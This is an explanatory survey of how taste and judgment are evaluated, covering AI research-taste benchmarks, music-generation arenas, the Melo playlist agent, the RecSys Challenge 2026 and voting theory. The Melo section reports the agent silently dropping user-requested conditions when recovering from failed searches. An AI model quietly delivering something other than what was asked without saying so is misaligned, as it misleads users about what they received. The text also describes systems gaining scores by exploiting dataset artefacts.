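The 19 AI models scored between 41 and 60 percent, averaging 52, and each score had a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Fable 5 scored highest, but if all 19 models had guessed independently, the luckiest would have scored about as well. Two results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69 percent on pairs from different questions when it could see the questions. On the 52 pairs without the overused proposals, it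 scored 62 percent against about 70 for humans, a gap too small to establish who is better. The results cover only models released between October 2025 and July 2026.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research taste. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed one model's estimated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. Fable 5's estimates changed by 4 points, no more than when it answered the same question twice. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders, but the models most affected by order still tended to score lower.

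Models also gave too much weight to the question. Both humans and models had instructions not to judge how well a proposal answered it. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right 31 percent of the time with the question visible and 47 percent with it hidden. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. This is more a failure to follow instructions than a lack of taste. The same choices might have been right if the raters had been looking for the best answer to the question.

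Baig and colleagues also tried showing models how the researchers had rated other proposals. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, improved from 59 to 66 percent, while Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 51 to 41 percent. In their explanations, models often relied on simple rules about which techniques a researcher liked or how often that person gave high scores. Baig and colleagues considered this a flawed shortcut and left the examples out of the main test. It is a flaw if the labels stand for good research judgment, but one person's scoring habits are useful if the model has to predict that person's preferences.

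In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the humans had discussed their judgments and the models had not. An author of the benchmark accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another reader thought ten minutes per proposal was too little time to form a considered opinion. Both objections matter because researchers working alone agreed with one another barely more often than chance. The study therefore does not show that a researcher working alone would beat Fable 5.

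### What the filters leave out

Each of the 135 proposals has about four scores, which gives at least 14,000 cases in which one researcher scored both proposals in a possible pair. TASTE keeps 92 of them. Baig and colleagues say they looked for cases where humans agree because disagreement leaves the right answer unclear.

This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes most of the difficult choices. Someone with funding for three projects can easily reject the worst proposals but will struggle to choose among several that seem about equally good. Experts disagree about such choices, as the two NeurIPS committees did about the best papers. If two models did equally well on TASTE but only one could predict when experts would be divided and what they would disagree about, that model would be more useful to the funder, but its TASTE score would not reflect this.

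The filters also let some contested pairs through, because they depend on one researcher's confidence and scores rather than on a vote. The outside researchers mostly agreed with the gold label on 63 pairs and were evenly split on six, and on seven there was no clear comparison. They mostly disagreed with the label on 16 pairs, so a model that correctly predicted the more common view on those pairs would be marked wrong. TasteBench avoids this problem by using majority labels.

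Without any filter, a result can be hard to interpret. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, and judgments that noisy would produce a tie even if one kind were better.

### Giving close calls less weight

An evaluator can keep the close calls but give them less weight. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions that have no accessible right answer but that people can make progress on by arguing, such as whether a moral theory is sound. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on its overall quality and on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how central the point it attacks is.

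Cooper and colleagues argue that people can agree about the quality of an argument more easily than about its conclusion. One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, since a statement about what someone believes is factual, but Anthropic's Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, and the same raters gave it between 0.95 and 1.

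When a model ranks two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, its penalty is the difference between their human scores. If the scores were 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty is 0.02, and if they were 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.90. Near-ties stay in the data but barely affect the result, so nobody has to choose a cut-off for excluding them. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, had an average penalty of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. The method doesn't settle whose judgment to use. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the ranking of models measures agreement with her.

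To see how much that matters, Cooper and colleagues compared her ratings with other people's by averaging the differences across the various scores. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld also rated, his ratings differed from her first ratings by an average of 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Two other raters were also closer to her than GPT-5 was.

They then studied 52 critiques more closely. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some. Before seeing anyone else's scores, Cooper rechecked most of her own, which reduced the average distance between her ratings and the group's eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. The group then met for seven to eight hours, under instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Afterwards, each person's ratings were between 0.058 and 0.069 from the group average. Cooper had therefore closed most of the gap by rereading carefully,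 which suggests that much of her original distance from the others was error. She could also consult AI ratings while rechecking, but she and her colleagues thought these had helped little.

Three large disagreements remained. In one, each side found the other's interpretation of a text implausible. Another was about how convincing an imagined example felt, and the third was about whether the text had already allowed for the objection. In other cases, people with opposite views of a critique's conclusion often agreed on how strong the critique was. Similarly, two music curators might prefer different dinner playlists but agree that one has a fair criticism of the other's choice, such as a loud song during coffee.

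This group reached closer agreement than the researchers in TASTE, but the two results are hard to compare. Cooper and colleagues measured agreement among people who had all talked to one another, with no outside raters as a check. Most of the raters were also authors of the project and may have shared assumptions from the start. A model might also do well without following the arguments. AI-written critiques in the dataset are usually weak and the authors' own long ones are nearly always strong, so a model could get many comparisons right by recognising the style, which would make it what Sturm calls a "horse". These problems have mattered more since August 2026, when *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) made the dataset the main part of a broader measure for tracking AI reasoning.

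### Citations as the verdict of a field

Some researchers judge a piece of work by what happens to it later instead of using expert panels. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's potential impact as its expected number of citations over all future years. They cite Hume and treat citations as a scientific community's version of the joint verdict of his critics.

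Tong and colleagues used 2.1 million papers to make about 720,000 pairs from the same field and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more-cited paper in each pair using the titles, abstracts and dates. An answer counted as right only if the model picked that paper regardless of which one was shown first. Their best model was right on 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent without this training, which is practically the same on a test of this size.

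The trained model also picked the paper with better review scores 88.5 percent of the time and the one with more online attention 86.3 percent of the time. If good papers attract more citations, better reviews and more attention, the model may have learned something about quality. But it may instead have learned which subjects and claims appeal to people, since that would also predict all three.

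On pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member and matched by date and subject, training improved accuracy by about 8 to 12 points, so the model probably wasn't just learning which researchers were famous. But it was given only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't check whether the experiments were sound. In one example, it chose a paper on an optimisation method over one on generating training data, partly because it predicted that optimisation methods would stay useful for longer. That is a sensible reason to expect more citations, but it has little to do with how well the research in either paper was done.

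Citation counts also depend on the size of a paper's audience and how long ago it was published. Tong and colleagues match papers by field and date to reduce these effects, but acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. Their test, like TASTE, leaves out close calls, so the high accuracy is compatible with the near-zero correlation between review scores and citations among accepted NeurIPS papers.

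Other choices of data give quite different results. *TastyBench* (2025) finds that leading models are bad at predicting how fast papers gain citations, and suggests that this measure may itself be flawed. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses the prestige of the venue where a paper was published, and finds that leading models without special training score near chance. Prestige reflects the decisions of editors and reviewers, so this measure again relies on expert judgment, including its errors. These studies used different papers and models, so we can't tell from the scores alone which measure comes closest to good judgment.

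Tong and colleagues then used one of their citation-trained models as a reward model to train another model to propose research ideas. Three LLM judges rated the resulting ideas as likely to have more impact than those from before training for 81.5 percent of the papers used as starting points. With a reward model that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73 percent, so the citation data explains only part of the improvement. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have had more impact.

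### Carrying out the ideas

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language models. They randomly gave each researcher one idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed and scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table compares these scores with those the ideas alone had received earlier, on a scale from 1 to 10.

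| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at first, but their scores fell significantly more and ended lower. The final difference was not significant across the 43 projects, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may produce better ideas. Evaluators still have a problem, because a panel that judged only the written ideas would have picked the wrong winner or missed a tie.

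The reviewers' comments help explain the change. When they saw only an idea, they often assumed the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed weak improvements, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

The later scores are still opinions, and they reflect how well someone carried out the project as well as the quality of the idea. Si and colleagues allowed changes to experimental details, and the researchers made about three per project. One AI idea had impressed early reviewers partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher replaced this with an LLM judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Researchers also replaced the human evaluations in five other AI ideas, though leaving out all six did not change the main result.

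The scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. Experts may hardly be able to recognise a promising idea, but noise in the reviews could also explain part of the weak correlation. If single reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.29, as the NeurIPS committees' results implied, the average of four reviewers would have a reliability of about 0.62. Two such averages would correlate at no more than that, even if the experts' early judgments captured everything there was to know about the ideas.

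Random assignment makes the comparison between human and AI ideas fair on average, but only one person carried out each idea, so a low score could result from a bad idea, poor execution or bad luck. Si and colleagues would have needed at least two independent teams per idea to separate these, and each extra team would have added another hundred hours of work. Playlists take much less time to test, so an evaluator could play the same list at several dinners and see how much of its success depended on the guests.

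## Votes, listening data and field tests of music systems

A song takes only a few minutes to judge, so researchers can ask thousands of ordinary listeners instead of a few experts. That many choices can show how opinion divides across a population and reveal differences between systems that are too small for a panel to detect. But a large sample doesn't help if the listeners copied one another or faced a different choice from the one the evaluator wanted to study.

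### The same songs in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how much listeners copy one another. The experiment, known as Music Lab, ran on a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. Its 14,341 participants were recruited mostly through another website popular with teenagers. Each participant saw a menu of band names and song titles, clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

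The website randomly assigned visitors to nine groups, which all had the same songs and started with no downloads. People in one group, the independent group, couldn't see other people's choices. In the other eight, people saw how many times earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. The researchers could then see whether the same songs became hits in all eight groups.

They ran the experiment twice, with different people. In the first run, every visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the visitors who could see download counts also saw the most downloaded songs at the top of the list. Each run had about 1,400 people in the independent group and 700 in each of the other groups.

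The table combines figures from two later papers, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) and *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if all songs are downloaded equally often and approaches 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads.

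| | First run: random order | Second run: sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the most popular song (counts visible) | 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity (counts visible) | 7% | 5% |
| Gini coefficient, counts hidden | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, counts visible | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Average difference in a song's share between groups, counts hidden | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
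| Average difference in a song's share between groups, counts visible | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average song's share of downloads is 2.1 percent. To measure how much shares varied when people couldn't see download counts, the researchers split the independent group into random halves. A song's share differed between the halves by about half a percentage point, roughly what chance alone would produce with around a thousand downloads in each. When people saw a list sorted by downloads, the difference was 1.3 points, more than half of an average song's share.

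Recruiting more people would remove the first kind of difference but not the second. Krumme and colleagues built a simulation that closely reproduced the results and extended it from 2,500 plays per group to 100,000. The differences between independent groups almost vanished, but groups that saw the counts still differed by an average of 0.8 points, because chance differences in early plays had influenced later listeners. A platform with a hundred million users can therefore have very precise play counts that would have been different if its first few hundred users had been other people.

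Popularity still depended partly on the songs themselves. Salganik and colleagues found that the songs the independent group liked best rarely did badly in other groups, and the songs it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight groups that saw counts, the averages from the two runs correlated at 0.93. Averaging across several groups recovers much of an audience's shared taste, but a real market provides only one outcome to measure.

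False information about a song's popularity can also become true. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, which used the same kind of website but reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. Most of the songs that falsely appeared popular then became popular. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

### What a download measures

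Even the independent group's downloads were an imperfect measure of quality. In 2006, Salganik and colleagues used the word "quality" for a song's popularity in that group. In 2009, Salganik and Watts called it "appeal" and warned that a song's appeal need not match its quality.

One reason is that people had to choose a song by its title before they could hear it, and at least half of them played no more than one song. Krumme and colleagues found that how often people clicked on a title was almost unrelated to how often they downloaded the song after hearing it. Suppose 200 people try a song with an intriguing title and 20 percent download it, while 100 people try one with a dull title and 40 percent download it. Both songs get 40 downloads, although listeners liked the second twice as often. Downloads per listen would show this difference, and in the first run that rate correlated at 0.87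 with the songs' average star ratings.

Krumme and colleagues conclude that other people's downloads affected which songs visitors tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If so, downloads per listen would be a fairly safe measure even when people can see download counts. But the evidence is indirect and rests partly on how well their simulation fits. In the second run, people who saw the counts downloaded 40 percent of the songs they played, compared with 38 percent in the independent group. In a third run, which Krumme and colleagues did not analyse, the figures were 19 and 14 percent. The counts may have led people to songs they were more likely to enjoy, or may have made them more willing to download whatever they heard.

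Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 older and more international people for that third run. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight groups of mostly young people, but it came fifth and sixth in the two new groups that saw counts. Across all songs, average ranks in the second and third runs correlated at 0.52. Some of the drop from 0.93 may be noise, since the new averages came from only two groups, but the two audiences' independent choices also correlated at only 0.37.

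Salganik and Watts also tried to predict how the downloads would divide among the songs when people could see the counts. Predictions based on the same audience's independent choices had 16 percent less error in the second run, and 38 percent less in the third, than predictions that assumed all songs would do equally well. Predictions based on the results from one group of the other audience had 2 percent less error than that baseline in the second run and 3 percent more in the third. Salganik and Watts call these results only suggestive, but the charts are probably a poor guide for judging a dinner playlist. It would be better to hide other people's verdicts, shuffle the songs, and ask people like the guests.

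### Voting on music made by AI

Voting sites for AI systems put some of this advice into practice. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a site of the same name, where a visitor types a request for music and two AI systems each generate a track. The site reveals the systems' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. It also hides how long the tracks are and delivers them at the same time, so that visitors don't favour the faster system.

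Visitors can vote for the first track, the second, a tie, or "both are bad". The last option records that a visitor thought neither track was good, which a ranking normally doesn't show. To encourage people to choose a track, the site lets them download the one they prefer, which may lead some visitors with no preference to pick one instead of voting for a tie.

Visitors must play each track for at least four seconds before they can vote. Four seconds is enough to notice bad sound but not to hear how a song develops. However, the site records when people play and pause each track, so researchers can check whether the ranking changes if they leave out hasty votes. The site also gives each visitor an anonymous code that links their votes over time, but it would have to play some visitors the same pair of tracks again to separate personal taste from error.

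Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, used a fixed survey instead, and published the results as a dataset called AIME. They had 12 AI models generate music from combinations of three tags for genre, instrument or mood. For 100 of these combinations, they added a track with the same tags from MTG-Jamendo, a research collection of existing music. The 13 tracks for each combination formed 78 pairs, or 7,800 pairs in total. For each pair, listeners chose which clip they preferred and which fitted the tags better, making 15,600 questions.

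More than 2,500 people each answered three questions of each kind. That is just enough to cover every question once, so apparently only one person judged each pair on each question. As with MIREX's single graders, this is a reasonable way to rank models, but it leaves no way to work out the human ceiling.

The commercial systems Suno and Udio did better than the existing tracks on the preference question. However, listeners heard only ten seconds of instrumental music at a time, and the existing tracks came from one research collection, not from the best music people have made. For tracks longer than ten seconds, including those from Suno, Udio and MTG-Jamendo, the researchers picked the ten seconds with the most energy to avoid silent passages. This may have given the longer tracks an advantage over those from models that produced only short clips.

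### What a leaderboard rank means

A high rank means that a system usually wins when the site's typical voters judge its typical requests. In the AIME survey, Suno v3.5 came first with a Bradley-Terry score of 1.184, followed by Suno v3 with 0.958. By the usual formula, a listener would prefer a clip from Suno v3.5 about 56 percent of the time, so first place is weak evidence of which of the two a particular listener will prefer. AudioLDM 2 Large came last with −1.366, and Suno v3.5 should beat it about 93 percent of the time.

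The mix of requests can also change which system ranks higher, even if the systems themselves stay the same. Suppose one system beats another in 70 percent of comparisons on electronic music and 40 percent on folk. If two thirds of the requests are for electronic music and the rest are for folk, it wins 60 percent overall and ranks higher. If only a quarter are for electronic music, it wins 47.5 percent and ranks lower.

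Music Arena's requests come from its visitors, whom Kim and colleagues expect to be mostly Americans and AI enthusiasts. A language model rejects requests that refer to artists or copyrighted music, so the site would not collect votes on "something like Nina Simone", which someone planning a dinner might well ask for. The AIME survey had no requests in people's own words, and its listeners were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services.

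Systems on the same leaderboard may receive different kinds of requests. Many of the systems on Music Arena can't produce singing, so the site sends requests that need vocals only to the systems that can. The Bradley-Terry model can still place all of them on one scale because they share opponents, but only by assuming that one score describes a system equally well on every kind of request. Separate rankings for songs with and without vocals would avoid this assumption.

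### A million users and one new feature

Votes show which of two tracks people prefer at the time, but not whether they will keep using a system. Streaming services can measure continued use with an A/B test, in which they give a random group of users something new and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. The playlist agent Melo, which powers NetEase Cloud Music's Muse Mix feature, has gone through such a test.

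From April 2 to May 10, about a million users took part. Half could use Muse Mix as well as the service's existing playlist features, and the rest had only the existing features. Wang and colleagues report that access to Muse Mix raised a measure of playlist retention by more than 2 percentage points and a measure of engagement by more than a minute. They don't explain exactly how they calculated either measure, and they give no margins of error. But with half a million people in each group, chance alone would rarely make retention rates differ by more than about 0.2 points, so the retention gain is probably real.

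The gains also held for all the service's playlist features combined. If people had only switched to Muse Mix from other playlists, the total would not have risen. Wang and colleagues therefore think Muse Mix attracted additional listening, though they acknowledge that users may just have been curious about something new.

The test measured the effect of access to the feature, not the quality of the agent's choices. Muse Mix also gave users a text box, a playlist title and an explanation for each song, any of which might have kept them listening. A weaker agent behind the same screen might have produced much of the gain. The averages also include people who never opened Muse Mix, so the effect on those who did could be larger. To isolate the effect of the agent's choices, the service could give everyone the same screen but have Melo choose the songs for half the users and an ordinary search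 engine choose them for the rest.

Wang and colleagues also tested Melo on 298 typed requests, running each three times. About 35 percent contained ambiguous names, 40 percent were rare or complicated, and 25 percent were ordinary. Because so many of the requests were hard, the failure rates don't apply to everyday use. The results cover misread names, failed searches and delays, but not how much anyone liked the playlists.

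When a search finds too few songs, Melo can reinterpret the request or loosen its conditions and try again. It did this in 5.8 percent of the runs, and 59 percent of those attempts eventually found enough songs. A recovered playlist can quietly drop conditions the user asked for, as with the request for Mongolian rock. This happened in 29 percent of the recoveries that began by loosening conditions and 14 percent of those that began by reinterpreting the request. As a result, only about 46 percent of the runs with a second attempt ended with enough songs and the core of the request intact. These figures are rough, because 894 runs would include only about 50 second attempts and 30 recoveries.

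Wang and colleagues argue that a playable list on roughly the right theme is more useful than an empty one. That is often true. But a user who keeps listening will add to the engagement figures whether she got what she asked for or didn't notice that the singers were men. If Melo said which conditions it had dropped, it could still offer such a list without deceiving her.

### Official answers that ignore the request

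Because tests with real users are slow and expensive, researchers also use conversations written by language models. The RecSys Challenge 2026, a competition for recommender systems, gave teams a conversation between a listener and a music assistant and asked them to predict the next track by ranking the 20 most likely from a catalogue of about 47,000. Each turn of the conversation had one track as its official answer. A system earned 1 point for ranking that track first, 0.63 for second, 0.23 for twentieth and nothing for leaving it out.

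Suresh (2026), in *When the Label Ignores the Request*, checked these answers in the one situation where the right answer is obvious, when the listener asks for a song by name. A simple program found 82 such requests among 8,000 turns, and in 41 of them the official answer was a different song. One listener asked for Parliament's "Mothership Connection (Star Child)", but the official answer was Kleeer's "Intimate Connection".

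The program sometimes mistook other text for a request. In a separate check of 40 turns it had flagged, 37 were real requests. At that rate, about six of the 82 would be false alarms. Even if all six were among the 41 conflicts, the official answer would still be wrong for about 46 percent of the real requests.

These conflicts come from the way the organisers' software generated the conversations. It set aside 16 to 32 tracks from a real person's listening session. One language model acted as the listener and could ask for anything. Another acted as the assistant and had to answer with one of those tracks, without using any of them twice. The track it played became the official answer, even when the listener had named a song outside the set and the assistant had to play something else.

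Suresh found that the problem grew as the pool emptied. The official answer contradicted roughly a sixth of the named requests on the first turn and more than two thirds from the fifth turn on. The answers accurately record what the simulated assistant played but are a poor guide to what a listener wanted.

This failure hardly affects the Challenge's main accuracy score, because only about 1 percent of turns contain such a request. Suresh compared two versions of one system that differed only in their training. The first learned only from the official answers and ranked the requested song first in 46 of the 82 cases. The second also learned from requested songs, which Suresh added as further correct answers in 1.5 percent of the training turns, and it ranked the requested song first in 66 cases. The official accuracy score rose only from 0.1908 to 0.1914.

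For the other 99 percent of turns, we can't say how often the official answer is bad. Many tracks would suit a request such as "something moody for late-night driving", but only the one that a language model picked from its small pool counts as correct in the accuracy score, even if a system chooses another that is equally good.

Systems can also score well by learning how the data was produced. Garg, Jain and Fazekas (2026), in *Multi-Modal Semantic Expansion with Constrained LLM Reranking for Conversational Music Recommendation*, found that when the last three official answers came from one album, the next came from the same album 58 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent normally. Moving the rest of the album up the ranking raised their accuracy score from 0.277 to 0.388 on one test set. They left this step out of their final entry because the pattern might come from how the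 organisers built the data. That seems plausible, since a person who had played an album straight through would leave a pool full of its tracks.

Accuracy counts for half of the final score, an LLM judge's grade for the assistant's written reply counts for 30 percent, and varied wording and a wide range of tracks across all conversations count for the remaining 20 percent. Garg and colleagues got an average grade of 2.60 out of 5 from the judge in the final round, down from 4.95 in development, when they used a better but more expensive language model. That drop affects the final score as much as a 0.35 drop in accuracy would, which is more than the 0.22 that separated the top two teams. A system can therefore gain more by improving how it describes its songs than by choosing better ones.

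It is also unclear whether listeners would agree with the judge. *Two Views, One Voice* (Yoo and Yoo, 2026) describes the system that came third in the industry track. A new method for writing replies raised its final score from 0.55 to 0.58. Yoo and Yoo point out that the organisers did not disclose which judge was used, and that better grades from it don't show that people prefer the replies.

### Checking requirements one by one

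A single official answer is too strict for most requests, and a general rating of how much someone liked the result may miss a broken instruction. *MIRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs each of its 100 requests to AI music generators with a list of requirements that someone can check by listening. Expert graders judge how fully the music meets each requirement and are told to disregard whether they like it.

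One request is for upbeat battle music for a video game set on open plains, with flutes, wind textures and African drums. Some requirements come directly from the request, such as the flute parts. Others are interpretations of what it implies, such as a "bright and cheerful major-key tonality". A language model drafted each list of requirements, and one of three music experts revised it.

A missing flute is a mistake, but another composer could reasonably write battle music in a minor key. About 36 percent of the 1,566 requirements are inferred in this way, so a composer could understand the request and still lose points because their taste differs from that of the expert who approved the list. Liu and colleagues report separate scores for stated and inferred requirements, so readers can see on which kind a system loses points.

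They also tested whether an AI model that listens to music could do the grading. On 1,536 judgments of single requirements, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69. For pairs of clips made from the same request, it agreed with the experts 80 percent of the time about which clip met more of the requirements. But only one expert judged each requirement, so we can't tell how close this comes to the agreement between two experts.

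MIRA is an agent that uses this kind of feedback to improve music. It writes its own list of requirements, has a music generator produce a track, checks which requirements the track fails, and rewrites the instructions. With nine tracks to choose from, it raised the benchmark score of a generator called ACE-Step from 67.6 to 76.3. The same AI model guided MIRA and graded the results, which could have inflated the gain. But two other AI graders also found an improvement, and so did human experts who didn't know which system had made each clip.

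The experts separately rated how well each clip achieved what the user wanted overall. On average, they rated ACE-Step with MIRA above MiniMax music-3.0, a commercial system, while the AI grader had scored MiniMax higher, at 77.0 to 76.3. The grader's gap is small, but an overall judgment can also depend on how the parts fit together or how much each requirement matters. The automatic score gives every requirement equal weight, so a missing flute lowers the score no more than a slightly weak ending.

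### Judging the whole playlist

Most of these methods judge a single track or clip at a time. The Challenge's accuracy score treats each of the 20 tracks separately, so whether they sound good together doesn't affect it. Its measure of range is how much of the catalogue a system uses across all conversations. Even the leading teams scored only about 0.03 on it, which added 0.003 to their final scores. Melo produces complete playlists, but Wang and colleagues left diversity and novelty out of their study.

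Requirements for a whole playlist are easy to write. A host might ask that no artist appear twice, that the first half be livelier than the second, and that nothing loud play during coffee. Judges could check each requirement and then rate the playlist as a whole. If two playlists met the same requirements but hosts consistently preferred one, the requirements must have left out something that mattered to the hosts.

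An evaluator could test song order separately by comparing an agent's playlist with a shuffled version of the same songs. Any consistent preference would then have to come from the order. If hosts truly preferred the agent's order 60 percent of the time, it would take about 200 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. A panel of curators would have to hold many dinners to make that many comparisons, but a streaming service could run the test in a day by shuffling the playlist for half its users and comparing how many in each group listen to the end.

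## What the theory of voting says about combined preferences

An evaluator who asks several judges for votes or rankings has to combine their answers into one result. That result can contradict itself, or depend on an option that nobody wanted, even when every judge was careful and honest. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, explains when this happens.

### Three consistent judges and no winner

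The three curators introduced at the start ranked the dinner playlists ABC, BAC and BCA. B beat A by two votes to one and beat C unanimously. That made B the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. If the second curator had ranked them CAB instead, A would have beaten B, B would have beaten C, and C would have beaten A, each by two votes to one. Whichever playlist the host then played, two of the three curators would have preferred the same other one.

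The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote about this problem in 1785. Each curator's ranking is consistent, so listening more carefully may not remove the cycle. One person can also produce a cycle by counting criteria. Suppose the lists rank ABC for mood, CAB for variety and BCA for pace. A judge, human or machine, who always picks the list that wins on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

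No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because scores always put options in order. The Bradley-Terry model, fitted to these three rankings, would give all the lists the same score and predict an even split for every pair, although each pair split two to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that some set of scores will match the majority preferences whenever they contain no cycle.

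### Arrow's theorem

Other voting rules avoid cycles but have different faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof in 1950 that some fault is unavoidable. His theorem covers every rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. In its usual modern form, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
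- The group ranking is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two, and not on where anyone places C. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails on consistency. Simply adopting the head curator's ranking meets every condition except the last.

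A slightly weaker version of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose there are three judges and the rule treats all judges alike and all playlists alike. By the independence condition, the rule must settle every two-to-one split in the same way: for the majority, for the minority, or as a tie. If the majority wins, the rankings ABC, CAB and BCA produce a cycle. If the minority wins, they produce the same cycle in reverse. If the result is a tie, the rankings ABC, CAB and CAB produce a contradiction. The judges split two to one over A and C, and over B and C, so both pairs tie. A and B must then tie too, even though all three judges prefer A to B. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it also covers rules that give some judges more weight than others.

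### What the theorem leaves open

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that decisions can't rest on direct public input. Which of the theorem's conditions matter depends on the decision, and an evaluator can drop some of them.

One option is to ask people to rate how strongly they feel. The theorem covers only rules based on rankings, so it doesn't apply to average ratings. Averages always produce a consistent order, and adding C doesn't change the order of A and B if nobody revises their ratings. But strict and generous curators use a scale differently, and averaging gives more influence to people who give very high or very low ratings.

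People's ratings may also depend on what else they see. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) describes a Finnish experiment in which users rated ideas from one to five stars. After giving one star, they gave the next idea one star 41 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent after giving five. The paper attributes the difference to the influence of the earlier rating, but part of it could come from strict users who give low ratings whatever came before.

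Cycles also disappear if people's preferences follow a common pattern. Suppose all the playlists lie on a line from quiet to lively, and each judge has a favourite point and likes a list less the further it is from that point. Voting theorists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of judges, there is always a Condorcet winner, the favourite of the judge in the middle. *Map of Elections* (2024) mentions two other patterns that guarantee a winner for odd numbers of voters. In the cycle above, each list came last for one of the curators. This can't happen with single-peaked preferences, because nobody ranks the middle of three lists last.

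An evaluator shouldn't count on preferences being single-peaked. One curator may care about tempo and another about whether the guests will know the songs, so one line can't describe both curators' preferences. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) found only one earlier study that measured how close real elections come to being single-peaked, and that study found that most were far from it.

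### A winner that depends on a weak rival

The Borda count avoids cycles by giving up independence. With three playlists, each judge gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last. Suppose five judges rank the lists as follows:

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda count gives A 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins. If the organiser removes C and counts again, A wins with 3 points to B's 2, although no judge has changed their mind about A and B, and all five rank C below B. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern of votes, with colours in place of playlists, to argue against standard ways of training language models.

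C matters because it widens the gap between A and B for some judges. The three judges who prefer A rank it one place above B, while the two who prefer B rank it two places above A, with C in between, so each of their preferences counts double. That could be sensible if C is a mediocre list, since judges who rank A below it may really dislike A. But every judge also ranked C directly below B, so C could just as well be a copy of B with one song replaced by a worse one. The extra place would then not be evidence of how much anyone dislikes A.

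More copies make the problem worse. Suppose a share p of the judges rank A first and the rest rank it last, and everyone ranks B above k inferior copies of it. A beats each of the other lists with a share p of the votes. B beats A with a share 1 − p and beats all its copies unanimously, so its average share is (1 − p + k) / (1 + k). B therefore wins the Borda count whenever

p < (k + 1) / (k + 2)

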